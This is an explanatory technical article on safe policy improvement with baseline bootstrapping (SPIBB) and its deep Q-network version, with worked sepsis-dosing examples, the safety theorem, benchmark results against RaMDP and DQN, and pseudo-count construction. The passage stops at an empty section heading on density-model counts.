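# Baseline bootstrapping in deep reinforcement learning with pseudo-counts and uncertainty estimates

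## Improving an existing policy from a fixed dataset

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) is a reinforcement learning method for improving an existing decision rule using only a record of past decisions and their results. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced it for problems small enough to fit in a table, along with a first extension to neural networks. The algorithm counts how often each action occurs in each situation in the record. It changes the existing rule where there are enough cases to justify a change and copies it everywhere else. The neural-network versions have to estimate the count because the same situation rarely occurs twice in a large problem.

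Reinforcement learning deals with tasks in which one decision affects the next. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that observes an environment, uses a policy to choose actions, and tries to maximise its expected sum of rewards. Usually the agent learns by trying actions and seeing what happens. In offline reinforcement learning (called "batch" in older papers), it learns from a fixed dataset and has no further contact with the environment until deployment. Laroche and colleagues had in mind systems that experts design by hand and engineers later optimise, such as dialogue systems, and fields like crop management and clinical tests, where a bad update could stay in force for years before anyone noticed.

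Treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a common test case. In *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), the task is to choose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) using only hospital records, because nobody tries out an unproven policy on patients. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) points out that these records show outcomes only for the treatments doctors gave. Suppose a hospital's specialists have written a dosing protocol and doctors have followed it with some variation. The hospital has kept the logs and wants a better protocol, but will not accept a worse one.

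### States, actions and values

The standard model for such a problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ (the patient's possible conditions), a set of actions $A$ (the 25 doses), transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $R(s,a)$ with absolute value at most $R_{max}$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, so earlier history matters only to the extent that the state includes it.

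A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The hospital's protocol is one, once it allows for the variation between doctors. The discounted return is the sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, so that with $\gamma = 0.95$ a reward twenty steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ afterwards:

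$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^\pi(s',a').$$

Given the transition probabilities, policy iteration finds the best policy. It computes the Q-values of the current policy, switches in every state to the action with the highest Q-value, and repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing.

Offline, the hospital does not know the true process $M^*$. It has a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of transitions (state, action, reward, next state), from which it can build an estimated process $\hat M$ by using observed frequencies as probabilities and observed averages as rewards. It also has the baseline policy $\pi_b$, the existing policy that the new one must perform at least as well as. In this literature, the baseline is usually also the policy that collected the data. The performance of a policy $\pi$ in a process $M$, written $\rho(\pi, M)$,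 is its value from the initial state.

### Why the best-looking policy fails

The simplest approach, which Laroche and colleagues call Basic RL, is to compute the optimal policy for $\hat M$ as if $\hat M$ were correct. It fails for a statistical reason unrelated to neural networks. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gives an example with a single state and 1,000 actions. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset holds 10,000 trials of it. Each of the other 999 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset holds one trial of each. About ten of those 999 will have succeeded on their only trial, so their average reward in the dataset is 1. The good action will almost certainly have failed at least once in 10,000 trials, so its average is slightly lower. A learner that picks the action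 with the highest average therefore picks one of those ten, and its expected reward is 0.01 per trial from then on.

Underestimates do much less harm. If the learner underrates a poor action, its choice doesn't change, since it was not going to choose that action anyway. But one large overestimate is enough to spoil the choice, because maximisation selects the action with the highest estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. More data from a good policy does not fix the problem, because the other policies remain as uncertain as before. The example's thousand actions are realistic because, as Buckman and colleagues point out, choosing an action there corresponds to choosing a whole policy in a problem with many states. A hospital with 25 doses and 100 patient conditions has $25^{100}$ deterministic protocols to choose from, and some of them will have high estimated values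 by chance.

An agent learning online would correct this mistake by trying the overrated action, getting a poor result and lowering its estimate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, stresses that this correction is missing when the dataset is fixed, and that the errors build up over the rounds of training. In the hospital's case, an overrated dose would first be tested when a patient received it under the new protocol.

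Laroche and colleagues tested Basic RL on a grid of 25 cells with four moves, where the baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. They ran the experiment 100,000 times, each time generating a dataset, training a policy on it and evaluating the policy. Basic RL beat the baseline on average, but its average over the worst 1% of runs (the 1% conditional value at risk, or 1%-CVaR) was very poor, at times even with large datasets. This happened because the baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large dataset held only one or two examples of them. When the researchers collected the data with uniformly random moves instead, Basic RL was safe with 100 or more trajectories. The poor results seem to have come more from the uneven coverage of actions than from the size of the dataset, and logs from a working hospital will nearly always have uneven coverage.

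### The tabular rule

SPIBB starts from a count. Let $N_{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the number of times that action $a$ occurs in state $s$ in the dataset, and let the user fix a count threshold $N_\wedge$. The bootstrapped set $\mathcal B$ contains every state-action pair whose count is below the threshold. (Some papers also include pairs exactly at the threshold. Little turns on it.) Inside the set the new policy must copy the baseline's probabilities. Whatever probability the baseline gave to the remaining actions in that state goes to the one with the highest Q-value. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set the update out as a formula. Let $a^*$ be the action outside $\mathcal B$ with the highest Q-value in state $s$, computed on $\hat M$ for the current policy. Its new probability is

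$$\pi'(a^* \mid s) = \sum_{a\,:\,(s,a) \notin \mathcal B} \pi_b(a \mid s),$$

while actions inside $\mathcal B$ keep their baseline probabilities and all others drop to zero.

The algorithm is policy iteration on $\hat M$ with this update instead of the greedy one. It starts from the baseline and stops when the policy no longer changes. Laroche and colleagues call it $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, after the set $\Pi_b$ of policies that satisfy the copying rule.

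They also propose a looser variant, $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB, which may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it above the baseline's. Its update goes through the actions from the highest Q-value down. An uncertain action receives at most its baseline probability, and the first well-sampled action on the list takes everything that is left. The paper works through one state with four actions, which can stand here for four doses:

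| Dose | Estimated Q-value | Baseline | Enough data? | Greedy | $\Pi_b$-SPIBB | $\Pi_{\le b}$-SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | no | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3 | yes | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| D | 4 | 0.2 | no | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The greedy policy always chooses dose D, whose high estimated value is based on only a handful of patients. Both SPIBB rules keep D's probability at 0.2 and shift probability from B to C, the two doses with enough patients to compare. The rules differ on dose A, which looks bad but has little data. $\Pi_b$-SPIBB still gives it to one patient in ten, while the variant drops it. Based on the estimates in the table, the expected value in this state rises from 2.6 under the baseline to 3.0 under $\Pi_b$-SPIBB and 3.2 under the variant.

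Under this rule, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB can change the policy in a state only if at least two of its actions have enough data. If only one does, that action gets its own probability back. A rarely used dose also stays rare, however good it may be, until someone collects more data on it. On randomly generated MDPs with a poor baseline, Laroche and colleagues found SPIBB too cautious on small datasets, where Basic RL did better and was also safe. With a near-optimal baseline, SPIBB did better than Basic RL, and only the SPIBB algorithms, among the methods compared, stayed safe in the worst 1% of runs.

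Reward-adjusted MDP (RaMDP), one of the methods in that comparison, uses the same counts to penalize value. It subtracts $\kappa/\sqrt{N_{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$ from each reward, so that actions rare in the dataset look worse. On the grid it worked well on average at $\kappa = 0.003$, though some runs on small datasets were still catastrophic. At 0.002 or less it behaved like Basic RL, and at 0.004 or more it produced policies that stayed where data were plentiful and ignored the goal. Finding a value in such a narrow range is hard without a simulator to test in.

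The looser variant usually did better than $\Pi_b$-SPIBB in these experiments, including when comparing their worst runs. This is probably because a sensible baseline avoids bad actions, so an action that is rare in the log is more often than not a poor one, and dropping it does little harm. With randomly collected data, an action's rarity no longer suggests that it is poor, and $\Pi_b$-SPIBB did slightly better.

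### The safety theorem

For $\Pi_b$-SPIBB there is also a proof. Put in words, if the baseline collected the data, then with high probability the new policy performs at least as well as the baseline in the true environment, up to a margin that shrinks as the threshold rises. Formally, let $\pi$ be the policy that the algorithm returns. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\rho(\pi, M^*) \ \ge\ \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta,$$

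$$\zeta = \frac{4 V_{max}}{1-\gamma} \sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge} \log \frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} \;-\; \Big(\rho(\pi, \hat M) - \rho(\pi_b, \hat M)\Big).$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, $\zeta$ the admissible loss, $V_{max}$ a known upper bound on the absolute value of any return (at most $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$), $\gamma$ the discount factor, $N_\wedge$ the count threshold, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. $M^*$ and $\hat M$ are the true and estimated processes. The main text of the 2019 paper mistakenly prints the logarithm outside the square root. The paper's appendix has it inside, as does the restatement in *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023).

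The square-root term covers estimation error, and halving it requires quadrupling the threshold. The bracket is the improvement that the estimated process predicts. It cannot be negative, because the baseline obeys the copying rule and the algorithm returns the best policy that does. If the predicted gain is larger than the error term, $\zeta$ drops below zero and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. A high threshold makes the error term small but leaves little room for any gain. Engelen, Pérez and Suilen (2025) note in *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* that the thresholds the formula requires are far too high to use in practice, and that users choose $N_\wedge$ by hand.

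The looser variant has no such guarantee, as Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) also note in their survey of these methods, *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*. The theorem also assumes that the baseline's probabilities are known. A hospital could hardly write down these probabilities for its doctors, and *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses the case where one must infer the baseline from the log. "Safe" here means only "probably not much worse than before". Galesloot and colleagues object that this sets no limit on actual harm, since a policy that copies a dangerous protocol will also endanger patients.

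### Three uses of the word "bootstrap"

In baseline bootstrapping, "bootstrapping" means falling back on the baseline's action probabilities where data are scarce. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning, it usually means updating an estimate partly from other learned estimates, without waiting for the final outcome, as the textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* explains. For example, a learner bootstraps when it revises the value of a patient's present state using its own estimate for the next state, whether or not any baseline exists. Statisticians, following Bradley Efron, use the term for resampling a dataset many times, with replacement, to see how much a result varies.

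The three kinds of bootstrapping are unrelated, but one program can use all of them. It might train several networks on resampled data, compute their training targets from their own value estimates, and copy the baseline policy wherever the networks disagree. The term "bootstrapped set" is used only in baseline bootstrapping.

### From tables to networks

A table needs a row for every state, which is hopeless for images or for long lists of measurements. Deep Q-learning, usually called DQN after its deep Q-network, puts a neural network in the table's place. The network takes a state as input and returns one Q-value for each action. Training draws recorded transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ and adjusts the network's weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards the target

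$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a').$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents two techniques that keep this training stable. Experience replay stores past transitions and reuses them, so the network does not learn only from its latest steps. A target network, an older copy of the weights, supplies the Q-values in $y$, so the target does not shift with every update. When learning online, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, sometimes takes a random one, and stores the resulting transitions.

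DQN becomes an offline method when its replay buffer is fixed, though Buckman and colleagues class it as a naïve one. The maximum in its target selects the action whose value the network overestimates in the next state $s'$, and the update passes that error back to the previous state. The network also estimates values for actions that never occur in the data near $s'$, and errors in these estimates are called extrapolation error.

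The SPIBB rule, which Laroche and colleagues built into DQN, depends on counts of how often each action was taken in each state. A sepsis patient's state is a vector of measurements such as blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory values, and no two patients will match exactly. Almost every exact count is therefore zero or one. Where a state occurs once, one action has a count of one and the other 24 have zero. With a threshold of one, that action is the only one outside the bootstrapped set, so it keeps its old probability. With any higher threshold, it is in the set too. In both cases $\Pi_b$-SPIBB returns the baseline unchanged, however many patients are in the log. A threshold of zero removes the protection altogether.

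## Training a Q-network that falls back on the baseline

SPIBB-DQN, the neural-network version of the method, replaces the exact count with a pseudo-count $\tilde N(s,a)$, which also gives partial credit for similar states where the log shows the same action. If forty patients in the log resembled the current one and received a certain dose, the pseudo-count for that dose would be somewhat below forty. Laroche and colleagues calculated pseudo-counts from the distance between states. The rest of the algorithm is DQN on a fixed dataset, with a different training target and rule for choosing actions.

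### The algorithm

The inputs are the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold $N_\wedge$. The steps are:

1. For every next state $s'$ in the log and every action $a'$, compute the pseudo-count $\tilde N(s',a')$. The log never changes, so this happens only once, before training.
2. Put every pair whose pseudo-count is below $N_\wedge$ into the bootstrapped set $\mathcal B$.
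3. Draw a small batch of transitions $(s,a,r,s')$ from the log and compute a target $y$ for each.
4. Adjust the network's weights so that $Q(s,a)$ moves towards $y$. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the Q-values settle.
5. To act in a new state, compute the pseudo-counts there, give each uncertain action its baseline probability, and give all the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest Q-value.

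The target in step 3 is

$$y = r \;+\; \gamma \sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \in \mathcal B} \pi_b(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a') \;+\; \gamma \Big( \sum_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathcal B} \pi_b(a' \mid s') \Big) \max_{a' :\, (s',a') \notin \mathcal B} Q(s',a').$$

The first term is the logged reward. The second is the sum of the values of the uncertain actions in the next state, each weighted by its probability under the baseline. The third is the baseline's total probability for the well-sampled actions, multiplied by the value of the best of those actions. Together, the second and third terms are the discounted value of the next state for an agent that follows the $\Pi_b$-SPIBB rule there. If the transition ends the episode, there is no next state and $y = r$.

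*SPIBB-DQN*, a short companion paper by Laroche and Tachet des Combes, describes the two extremes of the threshold. When the threshold is zero, the bootstrapped set is empty, so the second term vanishes and the target is the same as DQN's. When it is infinite, the set contains every pair, so the third term vanishes, the network only estimates the baseline's Q-values, and the agent copies the baseline. *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which applies SPIBB-DQN to adjusting the angle of antennas, describes the same two limits.

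A DQN policy needs only its trained network, so the operator can delete the log after training. Because of step 5, a SPIBB-DQN policy also needs the baseline and a way to compute pseudo-counts for new states. With a distance-based count, that means keeping the whole log and searching it at every decision. Laroche and colleagues report that, for 10,000 transitions on one graphics card, computing the pseudo-counts took about 20 minutes, training took 25, and testing the policy on 10,000 trajectories took 15. The time to compute pseudo-counts grows with the square of the log's size, so computing them for 100,000 transitions would take roughly 33 hours.

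### One target worked through

Suppose a transition in the hospital's log ends in a state where four doses are possible. The reward is 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the threshold is 5.

| Dose | Baseline probability | Pseudo-count | Q-value | In the bootstrapped set? | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12 | 2 | no | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 3 | 5 | yes | 0.1 |
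| 4 | 0.1 | 1 | −1 | yes | 0.1 |

The uncertain doses contribute $0.1 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 0.4$. The baseline gives the other two doses a combined probability of 0.8, and the better of them has a value of 2, which contributes 1.6. The target is therefore

$$y = 0 + 0.9 \times (0.4 + 1.6) = 1.8.$$

Plain DQN would use the largest Q-value, which is estimated from about three similar patients, and get $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Evaluating the baseline without trying to improve it would give $0.9 \times (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 - 0.1) = 1.35$. The gap between 1.35 and 1.8 comes entirely from moving the first dose's probability to the second, and the log has a fair amount of data on both doses.

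The doubtful value of 5 still enters the calculation with weight 0.1 and accounts for 0.45 of the 1.8. If dose 3 were really worth 0, the SPIBB-DQN target would be 0.45 too high and DQN's would be 2.7 too high. In general, an error in an uncertain action's value changes the target by that error times $\gamma$ and the baseline's probability of taking the action. When the baseline has collected the data, an uncertain action in a familiar state is usually one the baseline seldom takes, so its weight is small.

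For a patient unlike anyone in the log, however, all four doses would be in the bootstrapped set and their weights would add up to 1, so the target would depend entirely on doubtful values. Even then, SPIBB-DQN would take a weighted average of those values rather than their maximum, so overestimates and underestimates could partly cancel.

In this example, the target changes abruptly with the threshold. It is 1.8 for any threshold above 3 and up to 12. At a threshold of 3, dose 3 counts as well sampled and takes over the probability of the first two doses, which raises the target to 3.96. Above 12, only dose 1 remains outside the set, so it gets its own probability back and the target falls to the baseline's 1.35. A later "soft" version of the method allows partial changes instead.

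### Agreement with the tabular method

The tabular algorithm, $\Pi_b$-SPIBB, first estimates the process $\hat M$ and then runs policy iteration on it. SPIBB-DQN learns directly from individual transitions, without estimating the process. Laroche and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent in finite problems. The target equation of SPIBB-DQN has exactly one fixed point, a set of Q-values that the update leaves unchanged, and these are the Q-values of the policy that $\Pi_b$-SPIBB finds on $\hat M$.

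The argument is short. Take a table with one cell per pair, and a pair $(s,a)$ that occurs $n$ times in the log. The value that best fits its $n$ targets, in the least-squares sense, is their mean:

$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} y_j.$$

The mean of the $n$ rewards is the estimated reward $\hat R(s,a)$. Each next state $s'$ appears among the $n$ targets as often as it followed $(s,a)$ in the log, which is how $\hat M$ defines its transition probabilities $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$. The equation therefore becomes

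$$Q(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi_b} \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q(s',a'),$$

and its solution is the Q-function of the best policy that obeys the copying rule on $\hat M$. There is only one solution because the update is a contraction. If two tables of Q-values differ by at most $d$ in any cell, they differ by at most $\gamma d$ after one update, so repeated updates bring all starting points to the same place.

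The proof has a gap for state-action pairs that never occur in the log, which is also where networks get into trouble. The paper notes that the value of such a pair is undefined, because there are no targets to average. The pair can still affect the values of others through the second term of the target, weighted by the baseline's probability. In a table, it needs a starting value. For Basic RL, Laroche and colleagues found that starting from the highest possible return gave awful results, and they settled on the lowest. A network instead extrapolates a value, and no transition in the log corrects it directly. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether SPIBB-DQN works with a real network.

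### The helicopter experiment

The main test was a simulated helicopter flying in a square area, seen from above. The state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity. Along each of the two axes, the agent can thrust forwards, thrust backwards or do nothing, which makes nine actions. The helicopter starts in the bottom-left part of the square with a random velocity. If it goes too fast, the episode ends with a reward of −1. Leaving the square also ends the episode, with a reward between −1 and 10 that is higher the nearer the helicopter is to the top-right corner. All other rewards are zero, so a policy's score is its average final reward.

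Random disturbances affect both position and velocity at every step. At the standard setting, the typical disturbance to position is a quarter of the distance the helicopter covers in one step at top speed. The result of flying at the corner therefore depends on chance, and a log of limited size will contain some lucky flights.

To make a baseline, Laroche and colleagues trained a DQN online, stopped before it converged, and applied a softmax to its Q-values, which gives higher-valued actions more probability but leaves every action some chance. They then generated 20 datasets with this baseline and trained 15 networks on each, 300 runs in all, for a range of thresholds and for datasets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions. Each network was small, with three hidden layers of 32, 128 and 32 units. They trained each one for 2,000 passes through its dataset, using a target network and Double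 DQN, a common refinement in which one copy of the network picks the best action and another supplies its value.

Plain DQN performed much worse than the baseline. Trained on 10,000 transitions, it had a mean score of −0.5, and its average over the worst tenth of runs (the 10%-CVaR) was as low as the task allows. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline's mean at every threshold from 1 upwards, and its 10%-CVaR also exceeded the baseline's from a threshold of 8 upwards.

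The baseline is one fixed policy, but it still has a 10%-CVaR because each evaluation used a limited number of flights, so its measured score varied between evaluations. Its worst tenth of evaluations therefore reflects only bad luck. A stricter test would compare SPIBB-DQN's worst runs with the baseline's mean. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, later reported that SPIBB-DQN also passes this test when its threshold is well chosen.

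The researchers trained so many networks because, in a preliminary trial on a single dataset, the quality of DQN's policy varied greatly with the random starting weights and the order in which training drew the transitions. This happened even though the dataset suited DQN, which averaged 1.7 on it. SPIBB-DQN gave stable results on the same data at thresholds of 4 and above. An engineer who trained DQN once and got a good policy could therefore have been lucky with both the data and the seed. The design also has a weakness. Because 15 runs share each dataset, the worst 30 of the 300 runs could come from as few as two unlucky datasets.

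Laroche and colleagues also varied the strength of the disturbances from roughly 0.6 times to twice the standard level, with the same baseline and 10,000 transitions. DQN did very badly at every level. In calmer conditions the baseline itself scored higher, so SPIBB-DQN had less to gain, which makes sense for a method designed to avoid being misled by chance outcomes. In the roughest conditions no policy could aim well at the corner, but SPIBB-DQN still improved safely on the baseline.

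### CartPole and Pendulum

Laroche and Tachet des Combes tried two more tasks. In CartPole, a standard task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and its score is the number of steps before the pole falls. They trained a policy, softened it with a softmax to get a baseline, and then made the task harder by replacing the agent's action with a random one half of the time. The baseline then scored about 78. With 10,000 transitions, SPIBB-DQN scored more than 90 and remained safe, while DQN averaged 33 with a 10%-CVaR of 13.

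SPIBB-DQN's gain of about 15% over the baseline is small compared with how far DQN falls below both, so most of the benefit on this task comes from not degrading a policy that already worked. CartPole also has only two actions, so SPIBB-DQN can change the policy in a state only if both actions have reached the threshold there. On Pendulum, where the agent has to swing a weight up and balance it, the same paper mentions only "marginal improvements" and gives no figures.

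### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

DQN is a weak opponent, because it has no protection against thin data. A more telling comparison is with RaMDP, which lowers the reward of rare actions and which, according to Laroche and Tachet des Combes, was the only other offline method of the time that extended easily to networks. Its target is

$$y = r - \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{\tilde N(s,a)}} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

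where $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty. SPIBB-DQN uses the same pseudo-counts to decide how much to trust the values in the next state.

Marek Petrik, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and Yinlam Chow proposed RaMDP in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (2016). The original version is provably safe. It uses a penalty of $\frac{\gamma R_{max}}{1-\gamma}\, e(s,a)$, where $e(s,a)$ is an upper bound on the error in the estimated transition probabilities. This penalty is large enough that a policy's value under the adjusted rewards is never higher than its true value. The algorithm returns the new policy if its adjusted value is higher than the best performance the baseline could plausibly have, and otherwise returns the baseline.

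This was far too strict to use. With the constants from their tabular experiments, Laroche and colleagues calculated a penalty of about $100/\sqrt{N}$ in tasks where the largest reward was 1. The final safety test failed every time. They therefore made $\kappa$ a tunable parameter and reported RaMDP's results without the test, so the version in these comparisons no longer has its guarantee.

A further weakness of the network version is that it never directly penalises an action missing from the log. The penalty applies only to the pair $(s,a)$ of a recorded transition. Such a pair has a pseudo-count of at least 1, because it resembles itself perfectly, so the penalty never exceeds $\kappa$. But the maximum over $a'$ still ranges over every action in the next state. In the worked example, dose 3 would keep its value of 5 unless the few transitions with that dose had already lowered it. A dose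 that no similar patient had received would go unpenalised, except where the network generalised from its neighbours.

Two papers report different results for RaMDP on the helicopter task. Laroche and colleagues tried eight values of $\kappa$ from 0.001 to 0.1, with 75 runs each on 10,000-transition datasets, and RaMDP did slightly better than DQN but stayed far below the baseline. They had expected the best value to be larger than the 0.003 that worked on the grid, since the helicopter's rewards are larger, but it seems they didn't try large enough values. When Nadjahi and colleagues repeated the comparison with each method at its best setting, RaMDP's mean was well above the baseline's on 10,000 transitions. Each cell below gives the mean score, followed by the 10%-CVaR. For the baseline these were 2.30 and 1.59.

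| Transitions | SPIBB-DQN | RaMDP | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.74 / 1.91 | not reported | −0.91 / −1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −1.00 |
| 6,000 | 3.30 / 2.41 | not reported | 0.07 / −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 / −1.00 |

*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* reports similar results from 1,000 datasets per algorithm. With $\kappa = 1$ and 10,000 transitions, RaMDP averaged 3.16, compared with 2.27 for the baseline and 3.34 for SPIBB-DQN. This $\kappa$ is ten times the largest value in the first search.

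Laroche and Tachet des Combes searched values of $\kappa$ from 0.001 to 1,000, including the value that later worked, but RaMDP still stayed far below the baseline. Something other than the search range must therefore have changed between the papers. The first experiments used Keras and TensorFlow, while Nadjahi and colleagues used PyTorch, as does the public code in rems75's *SPIBB-DQN* repository. Plain DQN, which has no $\kappa$ to tune, also improved, from −0.5 to 0.22 on 10,000 transitions. Differences in the training code may thus account for part of RaMDP's recovery, but none of these papers discusses the discrepancy.

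The claim that RaMDP fails on this task is thus too strong, at least with 10,000 transitions. The case for SPIBB-DQN now rests on its reliability. In the experiment with 1,000 datasets, about 88% of RaMDP's policies beat the baseline, compared with 99% of SPIBB-DQN's. At the first percentile, the score that 99% of policies exceed, RaMDP scored 0.23 and SPIBB-DQN 2.39. A hospital that would train one policy and use it would find it hard to accept a one-in-eight chance of doing worse than its present protocol. With 3,000 transitions, the gap is much larger. RaMDP averaged 0.37 and almost never beat the baseline, even though the researchers had set $\kappa$ to 1.75 for the smaller datasets, while SPIBB-DQN averaged 2.85 and beat the baseline 93% of the time.

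Later work with a different algorithm supports the same conclusion. *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduces deep-SPIBB, a descendant of the method, and compares using uncertainty to restrict the policy with using it to penalize values. Restricting the policy gave better and more robust results.

### Larger and less convenient problems

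These tasks all favor SPIBB-DQN in several ways, one of which is that the researchers trained each baseline network themselves and could look up $\pi_b(a' \mid s')$ exactly for every next state. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* tests an inferred baseline on the helicopter task by training a classifier to predict the logged actions. With 10,000 transitions, the classifier scored only 1.88 when used as a policy, but SPIBB-DQN using it as the baseline averaged 2.97 and beat the true baseline in 97% of runs. With 3,000 transitions, the average fell to 2.29, about level with the true baseline, and only 58% of runs beat it. A small log both lowers the pseudo-counts and makes the estimated baseline less accurate.

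The researchers could also test every threshold and every $\kappa$ in the simulator and report the best, which nobody can do with patients. The best setting also varies between experiments. In the same paper, SPIBB-DQN used a threshold of 3 for the larger datasets and 1 for the smaller ones, well below the 8 it had needed in the first experiments to beat the baseline's worst tenth.

With the sepsis task's 25 doses instead of nine actions, the same log would contain fewer examples of each action, so more state-action pairs would fall below the threshold and the new policy would stay closer to the old one. If the action is a continuous quantity, such as an exact infusion rate, the target does not work as written, because its sums and maximum run over a finite list of actions. The 2022 paper on deep-SPIBB names continuous actions as an unsolved problem for that algorithm too.

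The helicopter task's biggest convenience is its state, which describes everything that matters about the situation in four numbers. States that are numerically close are alike, so a handmade measure of distance gives sensible pseudo-counts. Such a measure is less reliable for images, because two images of the same scene can differ in nearly every pixel. None of the 2019 experiments used images or a learned density model, which would estimate from the data how common a state is. Laroche and Tachet des Combes left pixel-based tasks such as Atari games to future work, because existing pseudo-count techniques would first have to be adapted to a fixed dataset.

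## Estimating how often a state and action were seen

If a pseudo-count is too low, SPIBB-DQN copies the baseline where it could have improved on it. A pseudo-count that is too high is the more serious error, because the agent then relies on a Q-value based on little or no data.

Most counting methods come from research on exploration, where an online agent earns a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. Many of them count only states. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) also tried counting state-action pairs but saw no significant gain, possibly because their policies were random enough to try most actions in a new state. Baseline bootstrapping cannot rely on state counts alone, because a hospital log, for example, may include thousands of patients with a common condition but none who received a particular dose.

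### Adding up similar cases

The 2019 experiments with SPIBB-DQN used the simplest construction, a sum of similarities:

$$\tilde N(s,a) = \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} \max\big(0,\; 1 - c\, d(s,s_i)\big).$$

Here $(s_i,a_i)$ are the state-action pairs in the log, $d$ is the Euclidean distance between two states, and $c$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A logged transition adds 1 if it has the same state and action, and 0 if its action is different or its state is more than $1/c$ away.

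The two papers print different values of $c$. Laroche and colleagues give $1-d$ ($c=1$), while Laroche and Tachet des Combes give $1-5d$ ($c=5$). Suppose the log contains ten transitions with the right action, six at distance 0.1 from the current state and four at distance 0.3. With $c=1$ the pseudo-count is $6 \times 0.9 + 4 \times 0.7 = 8.2$. With $c=5$ it is $6 \times 0.5 + 4 \times 0 = 3$. At a threshold of 5, the agent can change the action's probability under the first formula but must copy the baseline under the second. The first formula also allows many distant transitions to add up to a high pseudo-count. For example, 25 transitions at distance 0.8 give a pseudo-count of 5.

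The choice of $c$ greatly affects the pseudo-counts on the helicopter task, where each position coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and each velocity component from −1 to 1. With $c=5$ the cut-off distance is 0.2, which the helicopter covers in two steps at top speed. With $c=1$ it is 1, the full width of the square. If 10,000 transitions were spread evenly over all states and the nine actions, a motionless helicopter in the centre would have a pseudo-count for every action of about 190 with $c=1$ and about 0.4 with $c=5$.

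Both papers seem to describe the same experiment with the same results, so one of the formulas is probably a misprint. The narrower one fits the results better, because with $c=1$ a threshold as low as 1 would hardly ever have restricted the agent, yet that threshold raised the average score from far below the baseline to above it. Anyone reusing the published thresholds should check the code first.

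Euclidean distance also depends on the units. In the helicopter task, velocities have twice the range of positions, so they affect the distance more. Among patients, heart rate varies by a hundred beats per minute and blood lactate by perhaps ten units, so lactate would barely affect an unscaled distance. Dividing each measurement by its standard deviation fixes this but treats all measurements as equally relevant. With forty measurements, the irrelevant ones increase the distance between similar patients, and most pseudo-counts fall towards zero. In high dimensions, this method therefore typically undercounts, which reduces improvement over the baseline but not safety.

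Counting before training takes time quadratic in the size of the log, and each decision of the deployed policy then requires comparing the new state with the whole log, which takes time proportional to its size. In *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues (2017) reject such comparisons for exploration because the history keeps growing and they soon become infeasible. A hospital that reviews doses every few hours would easily have time for them. Because similarity is zero beyond the cut-off, a search index that retrieves only nearby states could also avoid much of the computation when $c$ is large.

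### Counts from a density model

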